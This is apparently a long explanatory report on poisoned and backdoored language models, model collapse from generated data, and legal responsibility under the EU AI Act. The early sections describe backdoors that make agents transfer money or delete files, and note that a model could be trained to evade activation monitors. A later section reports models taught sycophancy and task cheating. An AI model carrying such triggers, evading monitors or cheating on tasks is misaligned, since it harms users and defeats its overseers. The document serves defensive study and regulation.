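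Repair works much better when somebody knows the trigger, so a scanner that recovers a working trigger helps with repair as well as detection. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that a backdoor can correspond to a single direction in a model's activations, much like a persona vector. Simply removing that direction also weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests, so the method edits the weights one layer at a time and protects the part that produces refusals. Across six attacks, it reduced the backdoors' success more than any method it was compared with.

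In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) study a way to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. The defender plants another backdoor with a trigger she knows, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the original backdoor will disappear too. The researchers tried this 115 times on a tool-using model with 8 billion parameters, with backdoors that made it transfer money or delete files. Planting the defender's backdoor erased about 56 percent of the originals, and training it away removed almost all the rest. When the attacker had planted several backdoors together, planting the defender's backdoor erased only about 36 percent.

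In some runs, the attacker's trigger began to set off the defender's behaviour instead. The researchers also found traces of the original trigger inside one repaired model, although the model no longer acted on it. A version of the method failed on the search model in *Backdoor in the Loop*, where the defender's backdoor disappeared and the attacker's remained.

These researchers could count the surviving backdoors because they knew the triggers. The hospital doesn't, so it can't directly check whether its repair has worked. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to convert any neural network into one that gives the same answers but that no amount of ordinary further training will change, though a buyer would notice that the training had no effect. Further training is worth doing if the hospital has to use the model, but it can't make a suspect model trustworthy.

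The hospital could also monitor the model while it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that finding a trigger and detecting the moment of misbehaviour are different problems. In controlled experiments, simple detectors that read a model's activations recognised imminent misbehaviour very accurately without being given the trigger. An attacker who knew about such a detector could train the model to evade it.

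### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability $p$ that someone has poisoned a model in a particular way. If her scanner catches a share $d$ of such models and never flags a clean one, the probability that remains after a clean scan is

$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

The table starts from a probability of 10 percent and uses the results for Microsoft's scanner.

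| Kind of poisoning | Poisoned models caught | Probability after a clean scan (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger phrase with a fixed reply, tested by Bullwinkel and colleagues | 36 of 41 | 1.3 |
| Trigger phrase, tested by Sun and colleagues | 2 of 4 | 5.3 |
| Poisoning by task | 0 of 18 | 10 |

These percentages are rough because the samples are small, especially in the middle row, which has only four models. But a clean scan can be strong evidence against one kind of poisoning and no evidence against another. The auditor can report that a named scanner found no working trigger phrase in the model, and give the scanner's detection rate on similar models, but she can't claim that nobody has poisoned it.

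The auditor could claim more after a blind trial. An independent team would take the same base model and produce, say, 100 poisoned versions and 100 clean ones. Some of the poisoners should know how her scanner works, and they should use tasks and tones of voice as cues, not only phrases. She would then scan all 200 without knowing which were poisoned. If she caught 95 of the poisoned models and wrongly flagged two of the clean ones, a clean scan would lower her estimate of the chance that a model was poisoned from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent, for the kinds of poisoning in the trial. It would not reduce her suspicion of a company that had trained the model itself and knew how to hide a signature check in it. To rule out a hidden check, she would need proof of how the company had trained the model.

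## Do errors grow when models learn from the output of models?

A developer that trains a model on web pages can't be sure who wrote them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026 about 24 percent of the pages that a crawler could collect contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. Future models will train on those pages, so their training data can include earlier models' mistakes.

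Researchers disagree about whether errors grow when models learn from the output of models. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what to measure. The answer matters most to people who seldom appear in the training data.

### From church towers to jackrabbits

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) concluded that errors do grow. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on that output. They continued this process for nine generations.

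The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles (lower is better). Later models that trained only on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse. The ninth-generation model, given a passage about medieval church towers, wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. But when each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original articles, performance declined only slightly.

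Shumailov and colleagues call this process model collapse. In its early stage a model loses rare cases, and in its late stage its output has little in common with the original data. Rare cases go first because a finite sample can easily miss them, and later samples drawn from it can't bring them back. Suppose each new version of the lender's archive is a random draw of 10,000 records from the version before. A group with five borrowers has about a 42 percent chance of vanishing within ten generations, while a group with 50 almost never does.

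### A shrinking bell curve

The same thing happens to a bell curve, where the arithmetic is easy to follow. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from the curve and estimate its variance, a measure of spread, by averaging their squared distances from the sample mean (the maximum-likelihood estimate). We then throw the numbers away, draw 100 new ones from the fitted curve, and repeat.

Each estimate comes out slightly too low on average, because the sample's mean lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does. With $n$ numbers and an original variance of $\sigma^2$, the expected variance after $t$ generations is

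$$\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}$$

If each model is fitted to 100 numbers generated by the previous one, the variance shrinks on average by 1 percent a generation, to 37 percent of the original after 100 generations. A few runs that drift upwards raise this average, and a typical run ends at about 13 percent. At 37 percent, if the centre hasn't moved, values more than two original standard deviations away fall from about one in 22 to about one in 1,000, while values near the centre become more common.

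Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the variance on average, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that it still shrinks to zero in almost every run.

Now suppose that each generation keeps the old numbers and adds 100 from the latest fit, and the next fit uses them all. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that the expected variance then never falls below $1-2/n$ of the original, where $n$ is the number of real data points. With 100 real data points, that is 98 percent, even if every later number comes from a model.

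| Generations | Expected variance, old data replaced (%) | Expected variance, old data kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 90.4 | 98.5 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 98.4 |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01 | 98.4 |

Keeping the old data bounds the error because each new batch is a smaller part of the pile. The tenth batch is a tenth of it, so its random error moves the fit only a tenth as far, and its contribution to the squared error is a hundredth. The contributions add up to

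$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64$$

times the first generation's error, however long the process continues. When each batch replaces the last, every contribution counts in full and the total has no limit.

A bounded error can still be permanent. If the original 100 numbers happened to lean one way, everything generated from them will tend to lean the same way. Turgeman and Tirer prove that fresh real data eventually corrects this if it makes up a fixed share of each batch, however small. The correction becomes slower once more than half of each batch is generated, and extremely slow when nearly all of it is. The web's 24 percent is below half, but that figure covers all pages, and the share among new pages may be higher.

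### Adding data instead of replacing it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. To compare the two procedures, the researchers either replaced the existing data with the new collection or added the new collection to it.

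For a model with 9 million parameters, the loss on held-out stories started at 1.82. With replacement it rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth. When the researchers kept everything, it was 1.74 in the fourth generation. The slight improvement doesn't mean that the generated stories were better than the originals, because the later models also trained on more text for longer. To find out whether quantity explained the whole difference, the team also trained on equally large collections of purely generated stories, and the loss still rose to 2.18. The original stories therefore mattered. ("Original" is relative here, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories.)

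For pictures of faces, however, the error rose slowly even when the researchers kept the old data, and the generated faces stopped showing details such as glasses.

Error growth also depends on how the models generate text. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues used a setting that favours probable words, the tenth-generation loss with replacement was 9.85 instead of 2.91. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences, and this may account for some of the damage they saw.

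The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since Shumailov and colleagues also found that keeping some real data prevented most of the harm. The main dispute is over which experiment resembles actual practice. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that developers don't delete existing web data after training a model. But a firm that repeatedly fine-tunes a small model on the previous version's answers, and discards the older data to save money, is much closer to the replacement experiment.

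### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some papers use the term for any increase in error, some for error that grows without limit, and others for the loss of rare cases. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same curve showed that collapse had been avoided.

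The definitions explain some of the more alarming claims. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent generated data can halt a model's progress, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion can cause a nearly irreversible collapse. But a model that stops improving as its developer adds data isn't necessarily getting worse with each generation, and it could still be very useful.

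In theory, keeping old data is not always enough to prevent collapse, nor is it always necessary. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that keeping old data protects models that are mathematically well behaved, but that some models still collapse severely. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that a process can avoid collapse without keeping old data if the sample it generates grows fast enough from round to round. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that mixing real and generated data has helped in some settings and hurt in others.

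In a simple model, each generation is a random draw from the last, and eventually only one kind of record remains. The expected number of generations this takes is proportional to the number of records times their entropy, a measure of their variety. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that for data on the scale of the web, it would take trillions of models, so total collapse is not a practical worry. But small groups vanish long before that, and Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose real rare cases, though they can't say how many or how quickly. This concession is significant because Schaeffer also co-wrote the more optimistic study.

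### Why rare cases are a matter of justice

Losing rare data can be harmless, as with typing errors, but Shumailov and colleagues observe that low-probability events are often relevant to marginalised groups. If a chatbot gets better at standard English and worse at a minority dialect, its average score may rise while the dialect's speakers get a worse service because there are few of them. These speakers probably produced little of the generated text that caused the problem, and they have no way to make the developer include them in its data.

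Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot studied fairness over successive generations of models and found that feedback loops disproportionately harm the representation of minority groups (cited in Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026, *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*).

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested a model with half a billion parameters on biographies from 28 professions. In each of five rounds, the model completed the openings of real biographies and was then trained on the results. A measure of the gap in how well it recognised men's and women's professions rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round and to 19.4 after five. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed in the first round, so the bias grew before that score could have revealed a problem, but by the fifth round the score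 had fallen from 42 to 32.

Meanwhile the model's perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6. The researchers measured it on each round's own training text, and a model can more easily predict text that resembles its own output. A developer who watched only this score would have thought the model was improving.

The effect on fairness was less clear when the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples. The gap between men and women widened at first but ended at 13.5, close to where it had started. By then the model's general knowledge was so poor that the small gap was not much of a success.

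### When bias grows and when it stays stable

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, explain why the same loop amplifies some biases and leaves others unchanged. They imagine a program that tags photographs of women in healthcare. Nothing in the pictures distinguishes doctors from nurses, and two thirds of the existing tags are "nurse". A program that always picks the most probable tag will label every new picture "nurse". If those pictures double the size of the data set, 83 percent of its tags are now "nurse", and the next program trained on it will favor that tag even more strongly.

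A program that instead chose "nurse" at random two thirds of the time would keep the share at 67 percent, but it would be right in about 56 percent of cases instead of 67. If people had already tagged some female doctors as nurses, it would reproduce that error indefinitely, because it only preserves the existing proportions.

Taori and Hashimoto turn this into a limit on how far bias can grow. Suppose a training method always produces models whose bias differs from that of their training data by at most $\delta$. If people label $m$ new examples in each round and the model labels $k$, and $\delta$ doesn't increase as the data grows, the total amplification never exceeds

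$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If $\delta$ is two percentage points and there are equal numbers of human and model labels, the limit is four points. It rises to 20 points with nine model labels for every human one, and there is no limit without new human labels.

In their experiments, image classification stayed stable, but gender bias grew rapidly in a task that identified people's roles in photographs. Text generators became more toxic and repetitive, more so with beam search than with random sampling. These loops involve only labels and text, while in the lender's loop the model's decisions also determine whose records exist.

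### Training a model to agree with itself

Some developers deliberately train models on the models' own output. In consistency training, a model might answer a question three times and train on the answer it is most confident in, or it might revise a draft and train on the revision. The method is cheap because nobody has to write correct answers.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what this does to faults that a model already has. They gave seven openly available models one of four faults, applied up to seven kinds of consistency training, and measured the fault before and after. With the methods that train on a model's own answers, the results depended on the fault:

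| Fault | Runs in which it became less common (%) |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72 |
| Cheating on tasks | 63 |
| Spurious correlations | 50 |
| Sycophancy | 25 |

This is probably because some faults are more stable than others. A model that flatters users does so in much the same way however they phrase the question, so its answers agree and the training reinforces them. Cheating takes many forms, so it is less likely to persist. When the researchers trained models on one answer per question, without selecting or revising answers, sycophancy hardly changed.

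In an experiment on Llama models, sycophancy grew by about 20 percentage points in models without instruction tuning but barely changed in instruction-tuned ones. All the faults were artificial, so natural ones may behave differently. Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing for harmful behaviour again afterwards. Their study covered only one round, so it doesn't show whether faults grow over generations. One round can also do other damage, such as passing on hidden traits through number sequences.

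### Tracking what disappears

A developer can look for losses before they become severe:

1. Collect human-made examples of each group or rare subject that matters, and keep them out of training.
2. Test every new model on each group separately, as well as on the average.
3. Have the model generate a large sample, then count how often each group appears and check whether its members are still typical.
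4. Compare the results with those of the first model. A loss of 1 percent since the last generation is easy to dismiss.

Counting alone can mislead in the third step. Zhang and colleagues trained image generators on a mixture of real and generated pictures of clothes and bags, and added random distortions to some of the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of its original level. Distorted pictures of other items were taking their place among the images labelled as bags.

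The developer also needs to know how much of its data is generated. A detector's raw count is misleading because it misses some generated pages and flags some human ones. If it flags a share $f$ of all pages, catches a share $d$ of the generated ones and has a false alarm rate of $a$, the true share is

$$\frac{f-a}{d-a}$$

For example, if a detector flags 23 percent of pages, and it catches 80 percent of generated pages and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones, the estimated share of generated pages is 24 percent. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, estimating the false alarm rates partly from pages collected before 2022, when there was very little AI text online. The rates have to be estimated separately for each language, because one detector caught only about 15 percent of generated text in a test on languages other than English.

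Generated text is much easier to filter than poison because it is so common. About five in six of the pages flagged here are generated, whereas only one in 4,200 flagged documents was poisoned in the earlier example of 250 poisoned documents. Deleting the flagged pages would reduce the generated share from 24 percent to about 6 percent. It would also delete 5 percent of the human-written pages, perhaps including some of the rare cases the filter was meant to protect.

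A watermark makes detection more reliable. The company that runs a model makes it slightly favour certain words according to a secret pattern, and anyone with the key can test a text for that pattern. But a short text contains too little of the pattern, paraphrasing weakens it, and anyone who runs an open model can leave the watermark out. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that AI companies share information about what their models have produced, which would help only with text from the companies that take part.

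### Keeping human data and checking the rest

Developers can also keep a fixed collection of text from before chatbots were common. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the leading AI companies already have one. Shumailov and colleagues point out that this favours early entrants, since newcomers have to start from a web that contains more model output. An old collection also lacks information about recent events, and groups that wrote little online before 2022 will remain rare in it. Developers will therefore still need to commission or collect new human data, especially from small groups.

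Generated data is safer when something outside the model checks it. A program can run generated code, a calculator can check a sum, and a speaker of a dialect can judge whether a sentence in it sounds right. But the check has to be free of the fault it is meant to catch. When Africa and Mani had a separate reward model choose the training answers, sycophancy still grew. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which filtering generated data against local reference examples mainly removed rare cases.

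### A test on real web data

Models have improved greatly while the web has filled with generated text, which is good evidence against a general collapse. But it is weak evidence about rare cases, because developers have also changed their models, filters and amount of data. Laboratory experiments don't settle the question either, because on the real web newer models generate the newer text and people choose which of it to publish.

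Researchers could run a better test with the archive that Visokay and colleagues used, which has 71 snapshots of the web from 2019 to 2026. They would train identical models on the same amount of text from each year. For each year, they would train a second model with the generated pages replaced by human-written pages on similar subjects and in the same languages. They would test every model on human-made examples from large and small groups, including recent examples whose origin they could confirm.

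If generated text does growing harm, the difference between the two models should widen each year. It might widen only for small groups, in which case the average would support the optimists even though the pessimists were right about the people most at risk. If the difference stayed small for every group, keeping old data would be limiting the harm on the real web as well as in theory.

The second set of models would still be trained on some generated text, because detectors don't catch all of it. Comparing languages would provide a useful check. In August 2026, an estimated 33 percent of English-only pages contained AI text, compared with 17 percent of pages with no English. If generated text is the cause, rare cases should be disappearing faster in English than in other languages.

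## Who answers for the failure?

If a minority dialect slowly disappears from the models that people use, its speakers will have trouble finding anyone to blame. No developer wanted the loss, and each can point out that much of its training text came from other companies' models. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of difficulty the responsibility gap. People normally blame a machine's maker or operator for what it does because that person can control and predict its behaviour. But a learning machine follows rules that nobody wrote and that its makers often can't predict. Matthias argued that if blame requires control, nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm these machines do, so society has to either give them up or accept the gap.

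### Blame for using a model, and repair without blame

One reply is that people can be to blame for the earlier decision to use the model. The lender couldn't foresee that its model would learn to rate one particular valley as a bad risk, but anyone who trains a model on old records can foresee that it may learn something wrong from them. Similarly, a motorist who drives at night without headlights is to blame if she hits someone, even though she couldn't predict whom. Unpredictability is a reason to take more precautions before deployment. The reply fails only where no known precaution would have helped. Before 2025, for example, a developer had no reason to suspect that a model could pass on a trait to another model through lists of numbers.

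Another reply is that people can have a duty to repair harm they are not to blame for. A dinner guest who faints and breaks a vase has done nothing wrong, but most guests would offer to pay for it. The law in many countries makes the owner of a dangerous animal pay for the harm it does, however careful she was. Unlike the nurse, the lender chose its model, profits from it and can spread the cost of its mistakes over all its customers.

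But people want more than money after a wrong. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) draw on philosophers who hold that responsibility includes how people respond to a failure, for instance by apologising or preventing the next one. An insurer could compensate the nurse, but it couldn't apologise on the lender's behalf.

The employee is responsible for the 50 invented borrowers because she knew what the model would learn from them, so there is no responsibility gap. The lender is mainly her victim. But if she had invented defaults to hurt the factory town, the lender would owe a new decision to everyone it refused as a result, even though she had deceived it.

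The gap is also small for the 300 reversed labels. The engineer could have predicted that a wrong code would produce wrong labels, even if she couldn't have predicted the model's exact scores. She shares the blame with any manager who gave her no time to count defaults by source. Once the lender has corrected its model, it should write to the applicants from the valley whom it refused.

The postcode example supports Matthias best, at least at first, because every record was true and nobody planned the pattern. That excuse became weaker after the factory closed, when loan officers who knew the town could have explained the defaults. The lender owes the nurse a fair assessment but not necessarily a loan, because she might fail the assessment.

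In the feedback loop case, blame begins when the board ignores the analyst's warning, and by then the harm is hard to repair. The lender can't compensate the right people because it doesn't know which rejected applicants would have repaid. It can invite the rejected applicants to apply again and approve some at random.

In all four cases, the answer depends less on how the model works than on who knew what, and when.

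### How the EU AI Act divides the faults

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest product requirements on high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed and brings it into use under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system, so the lender, which built its own model, is both provider and deployer.

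| Fault in the lender's archive | Main provision | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed labels | Article 10, data governance | Make the data as free of errors as possible for the purpose |
| Postcode | Article 10, data governance | Look for and correct biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination |
| Feedback loop | Article 15(4), robustness | Reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs |
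| Invented borrowers | Article 15(5), cybersecurity | Take technical measures against attacks, including data poisoning |

The postcode is a difficult basis for a claim because discrimination law doesn't usually protect people for living near a closed factory. The nurse would have to show an effect on some other fundamental right. She might do better with the general requirement of accuracy in Article 15(1). Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the Act as requiring providers to measure accuracy both overall and separately for each group on whom they intend to use a system. Such a test could expose the problem if the lender treated the town as a group.

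The rule on feedback loops also has a gap. Nolte and colleagues point out that it explicitly covers only online learning, in which a model keeps updating as new data arrive. The lender retrains once a year on a fixed file, so it could argue that the rule doesn't apply. Nolte and colleagues think the accuracy requirement may still oblige providers of other systems to deal with loops. Article 10 also requires providers to look for bias where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, so the lender would be unwise to rely on that argument.

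The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must protect them against attacks such as data poisoning, but Nolte and colleagues found no explicit duty to make them robust against unintended faults, such as those caused by accidentally contaminated training data. Nolte and colleagues suggest that political negotiations may explain the omission, because the first draft of the Act didn't cover general-purpose models.

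### When nobody can tell an attack from an accident

The distinction between robustness and cybersecurity depends on intent, which the training data often can't show. If the lender finds the 300 reversed labels after the engineer has left and the smaller firm has ceased to exist, it may never learn whether somebody reversed them by mistake or to ruin the valley's credit.

Whether bad data came from an accident or an attack matters because the legal standards differ. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but technical solutions against attacks need only be appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for accidents is slightly stricter, probably because providers have more control over their own mistakes than over other people's attacks. If they are right, a provider that can't explain its bad data has a reason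 to blame an unknown attacker. Their explanation doesn't fit some cases of poisoning well. A developer has little control over what strangers post on the web, but the lender could have checked its employee's records as easily as the imported file.

The Act also requires both technical and organisational measures for robustness, but mentions only technical ones for cybersecurity. The best defences against the lender's employee were organisational. Somebody could have compared new loans with the payment ledger, and a second person could have approved each new broker. The Act partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to take organisational measures to use a system according to its instructions.

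She may not count as an attacker under Article 15(5), which refers to "unauthorised third parties", because she worked for the lender and entering records was part of her job. A court could read the phrase broadly enough to include her, since the same article mentions data poisoning, or it could treat her 50 records as errors under Article 10.

Another EU law, the Cybersecurity Act, covers accidental threats as well as deliberate ones. Yet a provider can use a certificate under that law to show that it meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the two laws' definitions conflict, and want technical standards to clarify the terms.

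Judging the provider by its checks would be simpler. If counting defaults by source would have exposed the reversed labels, the lender was careless not to count them, whoever reversed the labels. Intent would still matter in deciding whether to prosecute somebody else.

### Rules that do not yet apply

None of these requirements binds the lender yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists directly, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices.

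The rules will apply to systems already in use on the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The lender's model could therefore stay outside the rules for years if yearly retraining doesn't count as a significant change in design. The lender could then keep feeding its own refusals back into the model without ever coming under the rule on feedback loops.

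The amendment also helps lenders find bias. Testing whether a model treats ethnic groups differently may require data on ethnicity, which EU law normally restricts. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The European Parliament and Council have extended this permission to deployers and to other kinds of AI, so a bank that bought its model from another company can now test it too.

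### A rule with a number in it

"As free of errors as possible" is open to argument, but China's rules for generative AI are more exact. Technical document TC260-003 (2024), the forerunner of a national standard that took effect in November 2025, barred developers from using a source if more than 5 percent of its content was unlawful or harmful. It also required developers to have people read a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the whole training collection, and at least 96 percent of the sample had to be acceptable.

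A sample of 4,000 is large enough. If 5 percent of a collection is unacceptable, the sample will contain about 200 bad items on average, and the collection has only about a 0.2 percent chance of passing, which requires 160 or fewer. If 3 percent is unacceptable, the collection will almost certainly pass. A regulator can repeat the test, and a developer can't easily dispute the result.

But the rule measures an average. The lender's 300 reversed labels make up 3 percent of its 10,000 records, so if a regulator applied a 96 percent rule to labels, the archive would probably pass, although every label from the valley was wrong. The rule is even less useful against a backdoor. If somebody plants 250 documents among 100 million, a sample of 4,000 has about a 1 percent chance of containing any of them, and one bad document wouldn't fail the test. A fixed threshold works well against material that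 is common and easy to recognise, which seems to have been its purpose. For credit scoring, a regulator would need a separate threshold for each source or area.

### What the law offers the people harmed

American law has no general statute on poisoned training data, but some older statutes cover particular cases. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit information or code and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. Damage includes impairing the integrity of data, so an outsider who broke into the lender's archive and added false loans would probably violate the Act. The employee's case is less clear, because the lender had authorised her to add records. If the lender is a bank, prosecutors could more easily charge her with bank fraud, since they would need to prove only that she schemed to deceive the bank, not that she damaged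 a computer. It is doubtful whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers someone who only posts false text on her own website and waits for a crawler to collect it.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the more useful statute for the nurse because it entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons. She could then learn that her postcode counted against her, but the Act doesn't forbid every bad reason. The Equifax order is a better precedent for people harmed by a careless firm, because the regulator acted without showing that anyone meant to send out wrong scores.

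The EU has come closer to making manufacturers pay for harm even when they are not at fault. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes by showing that a third party contributed to the harm. A patient who received the wrong dose of warfarin because of a poisoned model could therefore claim against the model's maker without first finding the poisoner.

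The nurse couldn't claim under the directive, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination on its own. She would have to rely on national law, and in many countries that means proving fault.

### Who gets the blame in practice

Several groups maintain public databases of AI incidents, compiled mostly from news reports. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 incidents from 2023 and 2024 that one database had labelled as privacy or ethics issues. Companies that develop AI, along with their partners, were responsible most often. Organisational causes, such as using people's data without their consent, contributed to 58 percent of the incidents, and technical causes to 12 percent. The reports gave no cause for 15 incidents.

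Only one of the 202 concerned faulty training data, and its report didn't explain what caused the fault. This doesn't show that such faults are rare, because a journalist can see that a chatbot has accused an innocent man of a crime but usually can't see the data behind the accusation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes an attempt to use language models to infer possible causes from incident reports, and says the analysis of incidents is still at an early stage.

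The databases are also likely to miss the kind of harm the lender does. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) finds that the databases favour sudden, dramatic events and neglect slow, widespread ones. Each refused applicant sees only her own refusal, which doesn't look like an incident.

Organisations don't always respond to a failure, even when it is clear who is responsible. In almost 45 percent of the 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues studied, the same organisation had developed and deployed the system, so there was no separate developer or deployer to blame. Yet these cases made up only 33 percent of the incidents with a recorded response. Most of the responses were also weak, and only 3 percent of the reports that the database's editors had tagged as responses were direct official statements from the developer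 or deployer.

When two organisations are involved in a failure, one can blame the other. A system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson replied that customers could adapt the model to their own practice. That might be a fair defence if the developer had told the hospital how to adapt the model and what would happen if it didn't. Otherwise each organisation can leave the other to check the model, and the patient can't know which of them should have done it.

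A larger study, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), gives a somewhat better impression. It classified the responses in 6,893 records from three databases. Depending on the database, 30 to 43 percent of the records mentioned an investigation and 13 to 16 percent a financial or commercial response, such as compensation or withdrawing a product from sale. Open denial appeared in only 3 to 4 percent. But these percentages exclude 2,803 records in which the researchers' program found no response or no incident. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone carried out the responses described in the news reports, and they note that a company that stays silent rarely makes the news.

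Companies seldom report their own failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had told American investors before and afterwards. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. In half the cases, they had never mentioned that type of risk. Their filings covered the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to public information.

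American securities law explains much of this pattern, because it requires companies to disclose what matters to investors. A backdoor that costs the lender money would belong in its filings, but wrongly refusing loans to nurses might not, unless somebody could sue or fine the lender for it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that regulators could make such harms matter to investors by holding companies accountable for them.

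Compulsory reporting to regulators could fill some of these gaps. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's rules on serious incidents don't require anyone to publish the reports, and that the legal definition excludes many serious harms.

### Records that would show due care

A developer accused of carelessness has to show what it did before anyone complained. Good intentions and a present-day audit don't help much, because the question is which checks it ran at the time and what it learned from them. The lender would need to keep:

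- a copy or fingerprint of every training file, with its source, the meaning of its codes, and the name of whoever added or changed each record
- the date and result of each check, including simple ones such as defaults by source, and the reason for any check that it skipped
- the test results for each group, and the name of the person who decided that they were good enough
- the log of the model's decisions that it also needs for finding feedback loops
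- complaints and internal warnings, with what management did about them

These records would have quickly distinguished the lender's cases. The names attached to the records would have identified the employee, the missing count by source would have pointed to the import, and the minutes of one board meeting would have shown when the feedback loop stopped being an oversight.

The AI Act will require part of this. Providers of high-risk systems must document where their data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it, and keep that documentation for ten years. But the documentation only describes the data, so a lender that had honestly described its import procedure and then deleted the file would have complied, even though nobody could have counted the defaults again.

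Keeping good records can also hurt an honest firm, because a warning that it wrote down is the best evidence against it. A competitor that never looked for a problem has nothing incriminating to hand over. A court can correct this by treating missing records as a sign of carelessness. Under the Product Liability Directive, for example, a court presumes that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered. A similar rule for credit decisions would help the nurse more than a right to sue, because she can't prove what the lender knew unless the lender kept a record of it.
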